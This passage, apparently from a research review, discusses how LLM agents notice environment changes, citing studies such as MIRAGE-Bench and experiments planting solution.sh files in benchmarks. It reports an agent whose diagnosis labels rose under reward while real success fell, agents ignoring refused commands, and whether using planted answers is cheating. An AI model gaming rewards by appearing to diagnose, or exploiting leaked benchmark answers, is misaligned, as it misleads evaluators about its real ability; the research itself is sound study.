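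Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a mixture of ordinary and changed tasks. Compared with training on ordinary tasks alone, this raised success on new changed tasks from 11.1% to 27.6%, while success on the original tasks hardly changed (56.9% and 56.2%). This is indirect evidence that learning to cope with changes didn't make the model so suspicious that it failed ordinary tasks.

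Rewarding the model for appearing to diagnose problems worked less well. In one experiment, the model labelled the purpose of each command, and part of its reward depended on trying new fixes after a command labelled as diagnosis or revision. The share of failures soon followed by such a label rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but success on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%, and the share of commands that failed more than doubled. An agent's report that it is diagnosing a problem is therefore poor evidence that it understands the problem.

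### What failure categories hide

Studies that classify failures in long tasks often don't make the distinctions that AGNI makes. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, sorted more than 3,100 runs by agents in web, operating-system, robot and database tasks, using seven categories of failure. Their "environment" category covers both disturbances, such as a network fault, and an agent's inability to detect that its environment has changed. In one example, the system refuses a command for lack of permission, but the agent carries on as if the command had worked. A total for this category doesn't separate agents that missed a visible change from agents that met a disturbance no agent could have overcome.

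*MIRAGE-Bench* isolates missed changes more cleanly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues freeze a run just before a critical decision and ask a model for its next action. In one case, an agent has tried to switch from a chat with Mike to a chat with Mark, but the screen still shows Mike's. An agent that assumes the switch worked sends Mark's password to Mike. Since the evidence is on the screen in every test, lack of exploration can't explain a miss. When the screen hadn't changed as expected, the models tested, all from 2024 and early 2025, took actions that contradicted the evidence in 21% to 56% of cases. The method scores only one action, so an agent that would have caught its mistake on the next step still fails.

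### Solutions left in plain sight

A change can also make a task easier. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the agents' environments. For the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench and the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-Bench, they put the solution in a file called solution.sh in the working directory. In AppWorld, they added a command whose documentation stated that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

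They counted a discovery when the file name or the documentation appeared in the agent's output, and an interaction when the agent then issued a command that referred to the solution. The table gives the range over three models, with ten attempts per task.

| Benchmark | Runs that came across the solution | Runs that opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench | 53–98% | 6–17% |
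| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

The discovery rates are high partly because of the prompts. In AppWorld, the researchers told agents to list the available commands before starting. In Terminal-Bench, they told agents to investigate every file they discovered, so an agent that didn't open solution.sh was also ignoring an instruction.

Like the harmless lava in NovGrid, a planted solution doesn't block the agent's usual route, so the agent can complete the task without reacting to it. Its success rate can therefore hide a failure to react, and can even rise while the agent reacts less often. When Engländer and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B a file-editing tool on SWE-Bench, its success rate rose from 46.9% to 50.9%, but its use of the planted solution fell from 17.4% to 11.3%.

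### Overlooked or declined?

Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents lack "environmental curiosity". In their account, an agent looks for and uses the information it expects, but doesn't reconsider its plan when it observes something unexpected.

But an agent might notice a planted answer and decline to use it. A file called solution.sh could be a trap, or using it could be cheating. An agent trained to do the work itself would have a good reason to leave the file alone, and the low rates of use would reflect restraint rather than inattention.

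Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through its next step, could help tell these apart. Engländer and colleagues had a language model read the three turns after each sighting in runs where the agent never used the solution. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 4.9% of these runs. On SWE-Bench, more than 96% of the traces contained no mention of the solution.

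The Terminal-Bench traces are less clear. According to the main text, agents' reasoning doesn't mention the solution. But in the detailed results, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it without planning to investigate in 44.6% of the runs where it saw the solution and left it unused. Some mentions may mean very little. In an AppWorld example, the agent copied "solution" into a list of available apps and moved on. Traces can also leave out reasons, so an agent may have considered the file even if its trace doesn't mention it.

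Changing the file's name provides better evidence. GPT-OSS-120B opened the planted file in 37.1% of Terminal-Bench runs when it was called solution.sh and in 37.5% when it was called README.md, a standard name for documentation. An agent avoiding leaked answers would have no reason to avoid a README, so restraint probably explains few of the unopened files. However, a README is hardly unexpected, so the result could mean that the agent opens few files of any kind, which is not quite the same as failing to react to a surprise. Adding an irrelevant file and counting how often agents open it would show whether relevance affects what they open.

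Both explanations can account for the effect of prompting. Telling GPT-OSS-120B, at the moment of discovery, to consider whether anything it had seen might be relevant raised interaction from 37% to 53%. A direct instruction to run the file raised it to 95%. The first prompt could have drawn the agent's attention to the file, or it could have sounded like permission to use it. More reasoning also increased interaction. Engländer and colleagues take this as evidence against deliberate avoidance, but more reasoning might equally lead an agent to decide that it was allowed to use the file.

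A cleaner experiment would tell the agent beforehand that it may use anything it finds, without hinting that a solution exists. If restraint were the main cause, interaction should then rise sharply. Researchers could also ask the agent afterwards what it had seen and why it left the file unopened, though a model may invent a reason.

Another option is to plant useful information that agents have no ethical reason to refuse. *Experience Rot* (2026), a study of whether agents check a changed environment before reusing old experience, found that agents used documentation attached to the task message, but used it much less when it was in the system prompt or a tool's description. Reading documentation isn't cheating in any of those places, so inattention explains the difference more easily than restraint does.
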